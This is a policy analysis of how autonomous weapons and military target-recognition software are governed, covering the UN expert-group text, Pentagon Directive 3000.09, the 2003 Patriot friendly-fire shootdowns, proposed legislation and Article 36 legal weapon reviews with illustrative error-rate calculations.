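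The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its draft of December 18, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The definition applies whatever the technology, so a drone that chose targets with a trained detector would qualify, and so would one that used hand-written rules about speed and shape. A weapon still meets the definition if an operator sets the type of target in advance, so Russia's V2U would be covered if it attacks vehicles as reported. The Molniya, whose operator picks the target, probably would not be covered, and neither would Maven's detectors.

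The draft would prohibit using an autonomous weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. Under the draft, states should limit the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and make sure that people can switch the weapon off in time or that it can disable itself. They should also test it, including with realistic simulations, and review changes that significantly affect how it identifies targets. Ukrainian teams retrain their models so often that the models might need a new review every few weeks.

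The draft sets no maximum error rate, but it would be hard to follow without one. For example, a commander can hardly anticipate the effects of a drone that searches for launchers without knowing how often it attacks other trucks.

In September 2026 the expert group agreed on a final text, which the Dutch foreign minister said 128 countries had accepted, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarizes a later Washington Post account of the last day, based on documents and three people familiar with the closed meeting. American and Russian diplomats, with about ten legal experts on each side, spent nearly 15 hours revising the text. They removed wording that required autonomous weapons to work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, and a requirement that people review AI-identified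 military targets before an attack.

The December draft contains neither word, so negotiators must have added them during 2026. Without a test for it, "reliable" would have had little more effect than it has in the Pentagon's principles. The lost review requirement mattered more because it covered the stage when a person can still catch a detector's mistake. Xinhua reporter Tan (2026) noted that several of the deleted clauses resemble parts of the Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons.

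Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, added that the final text no longer mentioned the design and development of these weapons, or making AI's targeting decisions explainable and traceable. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), it still found the text good enough to start negotiations.

At the treaty's review conference in November, most states backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but negotiations did not start. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened on the last night. At about 2 a.m., delegates were considering a text to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to all of those words. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had been replaced with "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions"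 had been removed.

The conference therefore gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument, and states will decide afterward whether it becomes binding. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 98 states supported or were open to negotiating binding rules. The Swiss foreign ministry called the outcome a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. The Red Cross's assessment is more convincing, since any single state can still block a binding text in 2028.

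### The four questions

| Text | Does it apply to a narrow perception system? | Does it demand measured performance? | Who checks? | Can it stop fielding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon principles, 2020 | Yes | Testing, but no minimum score | The Pentagon | Not by itself |
| NATO principles, 2021 | Yes | Testing and possible certification, but no minimum score | NATO and its members | Not by themselves |
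| Political Declaration, 2023 | Yes, including in decision support | Testing, but no minimum score | Each state | No |
| UN draft, December 2025 | Only in a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself | Testing and simulation, but no maximum error rate | Each state | It would ban some weapons, but it is not in force |
| Pentagon strategy, January 2026 | Yes, though it concentrates on frontier models | Speed, use and mission effect | The Pentagon | No, and a board can waive some requirements |
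| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Yes | Reliability, with no number attached | Military and intelligence agencies | Not by itself |

The principles are broad, but they apply only to AI. An ordinary database of targets is not AI, so the principles would not have required anyone to correct the record of the Minab school. The UN draft would not have applied to the strike on the school either, because people approved the target.

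## The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that choose their own targets, whatever method they use. It therefore applies to the Patriot air-defense battery, which combines a radar, a computer and missile launchers, and can fire in its automatic mode without a command from its crew. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. Their software used hand-written rules, not machine learning, so principles written only for AI might not apply to it.

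### The Patriot shootdowns

On the night of March 22, 2003, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery detected it. The battery's software classified radar tracks by features such as flight path, and the Tornado's descent matched the stored profile of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The aircraft also did not answer the battery's coded radio query, which friendly aircraft are meant to answer automatically. The screen showed an incoming missile, and the battery's crew fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado, Kevin Main and David Williams.

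A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the software's criteria were too broad because engineers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world rather than on the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's device for answering identification queries had probably failed. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers had a poor picture of the airspace. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board thought that if they had waited, the Tornado would have changed course and the software would probably have relabelled it.

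On April 2, Patriot missiles brought down a U.S. Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Central Command's investigators concluded that the system and its operators had mistaken the jet for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, describes the sequence in Army of None. A false track of a ballistic missile appeared on the screens, probably because Patriot radars were interfering with one another. An officer told the crew to bring the launchers from standby to ready, and because the battery was in automatic mode, it fired. The interceptors' seekers then found White's jet.

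Both mistakes arose where the software combined evidence from its sensors. It labeled the Tornado a missile based on its flight path and missing reply, although a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter doesn't reply either. For the F/A-18, it created a track from misleading radar signals, and nothing else in the system exposed the error. Either a correct label or a working transmitter would have saved the Tornado, so the classifier is one component to examine.

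A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operators had learned to trust a largely automatic system designed for heavy missile attacks. The task force recommended giving operators more control. Iraq fired few missiles. Patriots engaged nine ballistic missiles during the war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software recognized all nine missiles and mislabeled only one sortie in 10,000, it would still raise about four false alarms on friendly aircraft, almost a third of all its alarms.

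### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012, and the latest public version is *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It aims to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", which include any use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack, as in both Patriot shootdowns.

The directive classifies a weapon by the operator's role in choosing targets. A weapon that can select and engage targets by itself is autonomous even if an operator watches and can stop it, in which case the directive calls it "operator-supervised". A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may still find and identify possible targets, time the shot and steer the weapon during the final approach.

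A missile that locks on after launch can also count as semi-autonomous if the operator launches it in a way that makes it likely that only the chosen targets will be in the seeker's view. The same missile could therefore change category if soldiers used it less carefully.

A target group must be specific, such as a single formation of enemy tanks rather than all tanks of a certain model. An American drone that followed the vehicle its pilot had marked, as Russia's Molniya does, would be semi-autonomous, while one that flew to an area and attacked every tank its detector recognized would be autonomous.

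Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case between those two. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search for individual tanks nearby, they may be pursuing the group that the officer selected, or they may be selecting targets themselves. The directive does not settle which. A detector trained to recognize tanks would not resolve this either, because it cannot identify which tanks belonged to the original formation.

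The directive's definitions don't depend on training compute or generality. A drone that attacks whatever its detector accepts falls under the directive whether the detector is a frontier model, a network with 2.6 million parameters, or a few hand-written rules about speed and shape. In practice, the systems at issue are narrow ones. As of April 2026, the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reported that the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model within an autonomous weapon.

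The directive excludes cyber tools, mines, unarmed platforms, munitions that an operator guides manually, and autonomous systems that are not weapons. On the usual reading, Project Maven's detectors, a language model that ranks targets, and the database behind the Minab strike are not weapons. Yet the directive lists "cuing potential targets to operators" among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. A detector could need testing under the directive if engineers built it into an armed drone, but be exempt if it ran on an analyst's computer.

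CSIS argued in 2026 that officials apply the definition of an autonomous weapon to drones and munitions but overlook the software that commands them. It wants the definition to cover any software that can select and engage targets without an operator, wherever it runs. This would prepare the directive for a program that assigned targets to hundreds of drones. The change would not cover Maven as officers use it now, because people still approve the strikes.

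### Testing without a published pass mark

The directive's testing rules apply to both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, however the Pentagon buys them. Every system must be tested realistically against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures, and testers must look for unexpected behavior. If a weapon contains AI, they must also confirm that developers can quickly reprogram it on new data. After the first operational tests, software changes require further testing to confirm that critical safety features still work. The armed service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in the battlefield that call for new tests.

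A guidance module that only steers a drone toward a vehicle the pilot has marked would have to pass such tests before American forces could field it. The directive lists decoys and jamming among the causes of failure, so a fair test would have to include them.

The directive sets no minimum for precision or recall. It requires developers to reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels," which it doesn't define. However, it requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. None of the AI principles includes such a requirement. No such thresholds appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Pentagon has set them or how strict they are.

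Patriot shows how demanding a useful threshold could be. To demonstrate with 95% confidence that the software would make no more than one false engagement per 41,000 friendly sorties on average, testers would have to run it on about 123,000 friendly flights without a single mistake. Nobody could stage that many test flights, so testers would depend on recorded radar tracks and simulation. The value of the result would depend on which conditions the recordings covered. Recordings of peacetime flights with working transmitters would have missed the conditions that killed the Tornado's crew.

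The directive relies heavily on the operational test office, which oversees standards for realistic testing and approves the test plans of the largest weapons programs. Hegseth ordered the office to cut about half its staff.

### The senior review

An autonomous weapon without an exemption needs high-level approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve fielding. A working group that includes lawyers, testers and AI specialists advises them. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, is the under secretary for research and engineering.

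At the development stage, these officials check that the design lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The weapon must complete its attacks within the area and time its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. The officials also check that the design and the plan for using it account for risks to anything that is not a target. At the fielding stage, they verify that testers have assessed the weapon's reliability under realistic conditions, that its developers can correct mistakes quickly and that someone will monitor it in service. The weapon needs a legal review at both stages. If the process doesn't end in approval, the directive's flow chart reads "Do not develop or field the system."

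According to the Congressional Research Service, the requirement of human judgment can be met without manual control of the weapon. A person can assess the surroundings and decide to launch, and the weapon can then operate by itself. Just Security notes that American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the wording was deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgment depends on the situation.

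The directive does not ban any type of weapon or require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each attack, though many people believe it does. Lawfare describes the belief in a ban as widespread even inside the department, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* also corrects it. Before the 2023 revision, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in Pentagon policy, and the 2023 text doesn't contain it either.

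A Pentagon official claimed in June 2026 that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That can't be true of autonomous weapons, which the directive defines by their ability to attack without further help from an operator.

An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change "substantially". Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that the directive does not define a substantial update, or how often the military should recheck a model that it keeps retraining. American units could not keep up with new decoys if three senior officials had to sign off on every round of retraining, but without any further review a detector could drift far from the one they had approved. Developers could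 instead test each new model on a fixed set of difficult images, like the one Ukraine's Avengers team keeps, and update freely unless performance dropped, which would trigger a new review.

### Exemptions and the waiver

These officials do not review most weapons with recognition software. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they are not intended to work autonomously in any mode. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they select only equipment ("materiel") as targets and defend bases, ships or vehicles with people in them against sudden or massed attacks. Supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed vehicles are exempt if they too select only equipment, as are autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. All of these weapons must still meet the directive's testing requirements and pass a legal review.

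Patriot's automatic mode fits the defensive exemption. There is a good reason for the exemption, since a crew facing a salvo of ballistic missiles may have only seconds to respond, and a missile that gets through can kill everyone the battery is meant to protect. But the exemption covers only equipment targets, and in automatic mode the software determines what the target is. The software labeled the Tornado, a crewed aircraft, as a missile. Even a correctly labeled enemy aircraft would count as equipment, despite the crew inside.

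The 2023 revision widened these exemptions. The defensive exemption now covers a weapon that protects a base from another location over a network. According to Breaking Defense, such a weapon could still fire if the network failed and its remote operator could no longer see what was happening. The battery that shot down the Tornado was also poorly connected. The revision added a new exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy researcher, told Breaking Defense that "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work", because a drone in enemy territory could treat almost any attack as self-defense. He gave the example of a supply-carrying robot dog armed with an automatic cannon, which could fight enemy tanks without senior approval if it wandered near them.

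The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the Pentagon intends to use them. Just Security describes the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril, as able to carry out an entire mission by itself. But its operator must approve each attack, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. If the Pentagon intends to use the drone only that way, it is exempt from the senior review, although its software might be capable of more. The directive prohibits commanders from using or modifying exempt weapons in other ways without approval.

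The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver clause does not mention the testing rules, so by its wording they still apply. Under the defense act for fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon must notify the congressional defense committees, but not the public, within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026).

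### How often the Pentagon has used the review

In March 2019, more than six years after the directive's first version took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. Breaking Defense infers that either no program had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality, or the deputy secretary had waived the review for any that had. Patriot and similar defenses did not need the review because the directive had exempted them from the beginning.

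Since the 2023 revision, officials have refused to discuss particular weapons. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* collects several such refusals from that year. In August 2023, a Pentagon expert on autonomy said that the department had started the review process and was applying its rigor, but that the details were classified. If so, at least one weapon had entered review by then. Nobody has disclosed which weapon or what the officials decided.

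Congress receives more information about autonomous weapons than the public does. Since fiscal year 2025, the Pentagon has had to send the defense committees an annual report on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement that runs through 2029. As of July 2026, Just Security had found no reports that the United States was deploying fully autonomous weapons for attack, and no official statement denying it.

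The secrecy also makes it hard to judge whether the 2023 revision worked. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) goes through the new text line by line. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original, told Breaking Defense that the old version required a review without explaining how to start one. Mary Wareham, who campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, objected that the clearer procedure helps the United States develop them. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. Both sides could be right, because a clear procedure helps developers get a weapon approved but also makes it harder to claim that nobody knew it needed approval.

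### The revision ordered in June 2026

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum on AI in national security, gave the Pentagon 90 days from June 5, until September 3, to update the directive. It also requires a review every year. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology could be outdated six months later, which supports frequent review but not necessarily a short deadline.

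Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected a week after the order. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that the United States could lose access to foreign bases after such incidents, which would give an enemy a reason to provoke them by tampering with hastily fielded weapons. He asked six questions, beginning with how the new directive would prevent friendly fire from weapons and from the recommendations of decision-support systems, most of which the 2023 directive does not cover. He requested answers by June 26. He had received none when NOTUS spoke to him about a week after he sent the letter.

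Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, was less worried. He told NOTUS that the existing text could accommodate new technology and that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. Commanders have strong reasons to avoid weapons that might hit their own troops, but Patriot crews still shot down friendly aircraft. Those reasons are weaker when mistakes would harm distant civilians.

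No new text appears to be public. DefenseScoop, which has followed the directive closely, reported the deadline in its June article *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Its later article on the Pentagon's plans for autonomous weapons, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), does not mention a revised version. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may not have released the new text. A 2023 law requires it to brief the defense committees within 30 days of any change, so some members of Congress may know which. When a new text appears, the exemptions will be the first part to compare, because the 2023 revision loosened the review there.

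The Pentagon is reorganizing around these weapons. On September 30, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command with powers resembling those of an armed service. Under a November 30 memo, it is to begin operating on October 1, 2027. The Pentagon had already asked for roughly $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in fiscal year 2027, according to CSIS. The group started in late 2025 with $225 million.

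The 2023 directive requires the armed services, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies to test autonomous weapons and submit them for senior review. Other combatant commands only have to use the weapons as approved. If the new command buys its own weapons, the directive should require it to test and submit them too. Otherwise the review would still apply to those weapons, but nobody in the command would be explicitly required to request one.

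### The Coons and Reed bill

The Pentagon writes its own directives, so it can easily change them. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed want to put much of Directive 3000.09 into law. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), would require a review of autonomous weapons and other "artificial intelligence capabilities" before prototyping or formal development, and again before fielding. Each approval would last three years. Weapons that the directive had exempted would also need a review, unless the bill exempted them too.

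If "artificial intelligence capability" has its ordinary meaning, the bill would cover Maven's detectors and the language models that rank targets. But its exceptions include "systems that are not weapon systems", which could exclude them. The drafters would need to resolve this ambiguity, since the answer determines whether the bill covers most of the targeting software in use.

The bill also sorts systems into two levels of risk. A weapon is at the higher level if its failure would seriously endanger life. An AI capability is at the higher level if it uses protected personal data or if its failure would "severely affect" the department's ability to carry out the mission. A detector that mistook a school for a barracks might not meet the mission test, because the department could still carry out the mission after destroying the school.

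Patriot would be better protected from scrutiny under the bill than it is now. The directive's defensive exemption covers only the defense of particular places and platforms, while the bill's covers any supervised weapon that intercepts a sudden or massed attack on equipment alone. The bill's testing duties would not apply to these weapons either, because those duties are tied to the policy from which the weapons are exempt. The weapons would still have to meet the directive's testing rules, but only for as long as the Pentagon kept those rules.

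One of the bill's exceptions contains a better idea, which is to allow a weapon that no person continuously monitors if the defense secretary finds it "safer and more reliable" than approved alternatives under human supervision. The secretary would have to notify the defense committees, any of which could object within 30 days. To make that finding honestly, the Pentagon would need error rates for both kinds of weapon in the same conditions. The directive doesn't even set a minimum score.

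The choice of reviewer is a weakness. The bill would replace three officials who must all agree with one, the under secretary for research and engineering, who would only have to consult the vice chairman before fielding. The under secretary is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer and has reason to want new technology in use. The shrunken operational test office would have to ensure the tests were rigorous.

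The Senate's version of the annual defense bill included parts of the same program in June. According to NOTUS, the bill would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not define what that judgment would involve. It would also require reports to Congress on incidents with autonomous weapons. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* covers the committee's approval of the bill, which had not reached the Senate floor by mid-June.

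### A definition based on machine learning, tested on Patriot

Simmons-Edler and colleagues would draw the line for extra oversight differently. They propose this oversight for risky machine learning that helps to decide or advise on lethal force, whether or not a person approves each attack. They argue that labels such as "fully autonomous" leave out software that shapes a decision without carrying it out.

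The table applies this proposal and the 2023 directive to the same systems, on the assumption that American forces field the weapons.

| System | Testing under the directive | Senior review | Oversight proposed by Simmons-Edler and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot in automatic mode, 2003 software | Yes | No, because of the defensive exemption | No, because it has no machine learning |
| Drone that uses a trained model to follow a vehicle its pilot chose | Yes | No, because it is semi-autonomous | Yes |
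| Drone that attacks whatever its trained detector accepts | Yes | Yes, unless waived | Yes |
| The same drone with hand-written recognition rules | Yes | Yes, unless waived | No |
| Maven detector that marks a truck for an analyst | No | No | Yes |
| Target database like the one behind the Minab strike | No | No | No |

Patriot shows a drawback of the machine-learning criterion. In 2003, its software misidentified a friendly Tornado aircraft, its criteria did not suit the airspace, and its operators trusted it too much. Simmons-Edler and colleagues list these among the risks of modern AI. They contrast AI weapons with older ones such as the Harpy, an Israeli drone that seeks out radars, which they regard as predictable because its tracking functions are simple. Patriot's rules were predictable in that the same input always gave the same label, but neither the Tornado's crew nor the soldiers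 who fired on them could have predicted that label, because they did not know that an ordinary descent would match the profile.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues could fairly answer that hand-written rules are easier to investigate. The British board could identify the criteria that were too broad and recommend narrower ones. If a neural network had misclassified a Tornado as a missile, investigators might not find any rule to correct. They would have to collect more pictures or radar tracks, retrain the network and repeat every test, and the new version might make new mistakes. That is a good reason to require more tests of trained models, but not to leave Patriot out. The tests that would have revealed Patriot's fault, including tests with friendly aircraft whose transmitters are broken, are the ones a trained model needs.

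Dropping the machine-learning criterion would risk making the rule too broad. Critics already complain that the American definition could include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out. A rule for all software that contributes to the use of force would be wider still and might include a map. A narrower rule could cover any software that assigns an identity to an object or person for targeting, whether through machine learning or written rules. It would include Patriot's classifier, Maven's detectors and a drone's seeker, and exclude a mine that explodes on contact. It would still not cover a target database if an analyst had typed in the identity.

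Simmons-Edler and colleagues also want a standing international group to set standards for testing these weapons, including how far a model's performance may fall in unfamiliar conditions. Each government would run its own tests and could keep sensitive details secret. The group would provide the numerical standards that the directive lacks, but the arrangement would depend on governments reporting their own failures, and the Pentagon does not even disclose which weapons it has reviewed.

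### The four questions

The directive applies to a narrow perception system that is part of a weapon, whatever its size and whether or not it uses machine learning. It does not cover a detector that only proposes targets to an analyst, unless the Pentagon treats the detector as part of a weapon.

Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing even for weapons that are exempt from the senior review. It also calls for minimum reliability thresholds, but no figures are public.

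The armed services test their own weapons under standards that other Pentagon offices oversee, and senior officials decide whether to approve autonomous weapons that are not exempt from review. No one outside the department takes part in testing or approval. Congress has no vote, but it receives annual reports and notices of waivers.

Senior reviewers can stop a weapon's development or fielding by refusing approval. None of the company frameworks or AI principles gives anyone that power over a target detector. The deputy secretary can waive the review, and semi-autonomous drones and supervised defenses are exempt from it. There is no public record of a refusal, and the Pentagon has said that no weapon came up for review in the directive's first six years.

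## Legal reviews of weapons and the status of target lists

Directive 3000.09 binds only the Pentagon, but most countries have a treaty duty to review the legality of a weapon before they field it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

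How much software the duty covers depends on three terms that the treaty doesn't define. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) gives the usual definitions. A weapon is an instrument for attacking people or objects. A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. A method of warfare is the general way forces use weapons or means, such as high-altitude bombing or attacks with drone swarms.

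A missile's seeker is part of the weapon, because the missile can't find its target without it. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for example, hold that a review of a missile must consider the targeting sensor installed in it. A detector that marks trucks on an analyst's screen is not part of any weapon, so Article 36 applies to it only if it counts as a means of warfare.

### Who has to hold a review

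More than 170 states are parties to the protocol, including Russia and Ukraine. Researchers know of fewer than 20 countries that conduct reviews, according to *Keeping up with conflict*, a 2019 article in The Strategist that Buchan cites. Governments tend to keep reviews secret, so the true number may be higher, but most parties probably don't meet the duty.

The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol. The American government has said that it doesn't regard Article 36 as customary law, which would bind states outside the treaty, but the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own policy. These legal reviews are separate from the senior review under Directive 3000.09, and ordinary weapons need them too. The Pentagon's review policy covers only "weapons or weapon systems", not other means and methods of warfare. A 1979 Army regulation limited a weapon system to components that directly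 injure people or damage property. Under wording like that, a lawyer would review a munition together with its seeker but not Maven's detectors.

Some lawyers find a wider duty in Article 1 of the Geneva Conventions, which the United States and Israel have joined. It obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the conventions. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, argue that a state that fields military AI without checking that it can be used lawfully has failed to take a reasonable step to prevent violations. On their reading, the duty covers software that is neither a weapon nor a means of warfare, and it continues after the software enters service. Buchan agrees that Article 1 requires reviews before fielding, but notes that Article 36 also requires them during study and development, and requires them to consider rules outside the law of war. In practice,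 Pentagon policy sets the scope of American reviews.

### A review in order

The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Weapon Reviews* (2016) describes how Britain reviews its weapons. Military lawyers who work outside the army, navy and air force chains of command conduct the reviews. They examine a weapon when the ministry commits money to developing a capability, when it commits to buying a particular product, and when the finished equipment enters service. One lawyer follows the project, collects test results and computer models, and drafts the advice. The procurement team checks that the lawyer has understood the technology, and a second lawyer must then sign the advice. If the lawyers decide that equipment needs no review, they record that decision too.

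Suppose an army wants to buy a munition that flies to an area, searches it with a camera and attacks the first armored vehicle its detector identifies. The lawyer starts with a description of the munition and its intended use, because a review considers a weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. A munition meant for open country may pass review on evidence that would not be enough for one meant for towns.

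Damian Copeland, a colonel in the Australian Defence Force, sets out the usual steps of a legal review in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024). A lawyer first establishes that the equipment needs a review, then looks for specific bans, such as those on blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. A camera-guided munition with an ordinary warhead would probably fall under none of them. The lawyer then applies the general bans on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike indiscriminately, and finally any extra limits the country has set for itself.

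Traditional reviews normally don't cover the rules on distinguishing civilians, avoiding excessive harm and taking precautions, because a commander applies those rules to each attack. This division makes sense for an artillery shell, because the gun crew chooses the target and the lawyer mainly needs to know what the shell does and how far from the aimpoint it lands. In the example, though, the detector picks the vehicle after launch, when the commander may know nothing about that vehicle.

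Copeland therefore proposes adding a "functional review". The lawyer identifies which targeting rules govern the software's task and what standard the software must meet, then obtains performance data and tests the software in realistic scenarios with varied terrain, weather and tactics. Australia added this step to its guide for reviewers, and in 2024 its forces planned to trial it for one to two years.

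A review can end in a ban or in approval with conditions. Australian reviewers may find a weapon generally lawful subject to stated "employment considerations". Buchan gives the example of an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that can tell soldiers from civilians at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can turn those results into a checklist for commanders, which becomes part of the rules of engagement.

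### The error data a reviewer needs

For the camera-guided munition, the lawyer needs to know how often the detector mistakes a civilian vehicle for an armored one, and how many civilian vehicles the munition will encounter. Suppose the enemy tank has driven away before the munition arrives, leaving only civilian vehicles in the area. If the detector mistakes each vehicle for an armored one with probability *p*, the chance that the munition attacks one of *n* vehicles is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

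| Civilian vehicles in the area | Clear weather, *p* = 1% | Snow, *p* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | 23% |
| 50 | 39% | 92% |
| 200 | 87% | Over 99% |

These invented figures assume that the detector judges each vehicle once and that its mistakes are independent. They show why a reviewer can't approve the detector without considering where and when it will be used. A lawyer might allow the munition in clear weather where scouts have counted at most five civilian vehicles, and forbid it in snow or in towns. The International Committee of the Red Cross position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) goes further and proposes confining such weapons to places without civilians or civilian objects.

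The reviewer needs a separate false-alarm rate for each type of vehicle, including ambulances and the army's own vehicles, because a detector might identify cars correctly but mistake tractors for armored carriers. Missed targets matter less legally, but they are still relevant because a munition that fails to detect a tank may keep searching and pass more civilian traffic.

Testing 299 vehicles without a false alarm would be enough to show a false-alarm rate below 1%, but only for one type of vehicle in one set of conditions. Covering five types in six sets of conditions, such as snow, dusk and smoke, would require 8,970 vehicles. The reviewer also needs tests against an enemy who tries to fool the software. Buchan mentions that someone might alter a school bus so that a system takes it for a military transport.

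The manufacturer often has most of this evidence. Goussac and Liivoja warn that trade secrets, classification and a shortage of technical expertise can keep it from the reviewing state. A buyer can't simply trust the seller, because a state that acquires a weapon must conduct its own review, even if another state has already approved the weapon. British lawyers require the procurement team to disclose the test results, and the footnotes to their advice list whatever they relied on.

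Good test results may not satisfy every lawyer. The ICRC wants an autonomous weapon to be understandable, predictable and explainable, and Buchan writes that without a technical explanation, a good record in tests "may be more luck than judgement". That is too harsh on a large test under realistic conditions, which is good evidence about those conditions even if nobody can explain the network. But without an explanation, the reviewer has little basis for predicting how the detector will behave in untested conditions, which is a good reason to limit approval to the tested ones.

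The law bans weapons that forces can't direct at a specific military objective, but it doesn't specify how often a weapon must hit the right target or what false-alarm rate is acceptable. Two honest reviewers could look at the table above and disagree about whether a 5% chance of attacking a civilian vehicle is acceptable. Goussac and Liivoja call legal review a procedural mechanism because it applies existing rules and can't supply standards that states have never agreed on.

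### When the model or the battlefield changes

Unlike a shell, a detector may change after testing, because engineers may retrain it every few weeks. Britain holds a further review after any change in a system's use or capability. The ICRC says a new review is required if a change, including one caused by machine learning, affects how an autonomous weapon selects or attacks targets. Buchan argues that only a material change makes a weapon "new". A lighter drone airframe would therefore need no new review, but a network defence program modified to attack enemy networks would.

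Retraining a detector on recent footage falls between Buchan's two examples. The detector's job stays the same, but each version accepts a slightly different set of objects. Under the ICRC's wording, almost any retraining could require a new review, while under Buchan's, the need for one would depend on how much the detector's behavior had changed, which someone has to measure.

A detector's average false-alarm rate can fall after retraining even if it misidentifies some kinds of civilian vehicle more often. Suppose that 90 of every 100 civilian vehicles are trucks and 10 are buses, and the approved detector wrongly accepts 1% of each as targets. After retraining, it accepts 0.5% of trucks and 4% of buses. Its overall false-alarm rate has fallen from 1% to 0.85%, so a lawyer who saw only that figure would think the weapon had become safer, although the weapon is now four times as likely to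 attack a bus.

A fixed test set like the one Ukraine's Avengers team keeps could show when a new version needs another review, if the lawyer had set a separate limit for each type of vehicle. Urgency doesn't justify skipping legal review, since Britain allows an oral review when troops need a weapon urgently, followed by written advice.

Even with the same detector, the chance of a wrongful attack in the example rises from 5% to 39% if families return to a deserted town and the number of civilian vehicles grows from five to 50. Copeland wants reviewers to keep monitoring a weapon's lawfulness while it is in service, so they would need to be told about changes like this one.

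A change in a system's purpose can also make a new legal review necessary. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) uses Project Maven's move from video analysis to targeting as its example, because an approval for the first use might not cover the second. Maven might also need a new review because of the checks Palantir added after the Minab strike.

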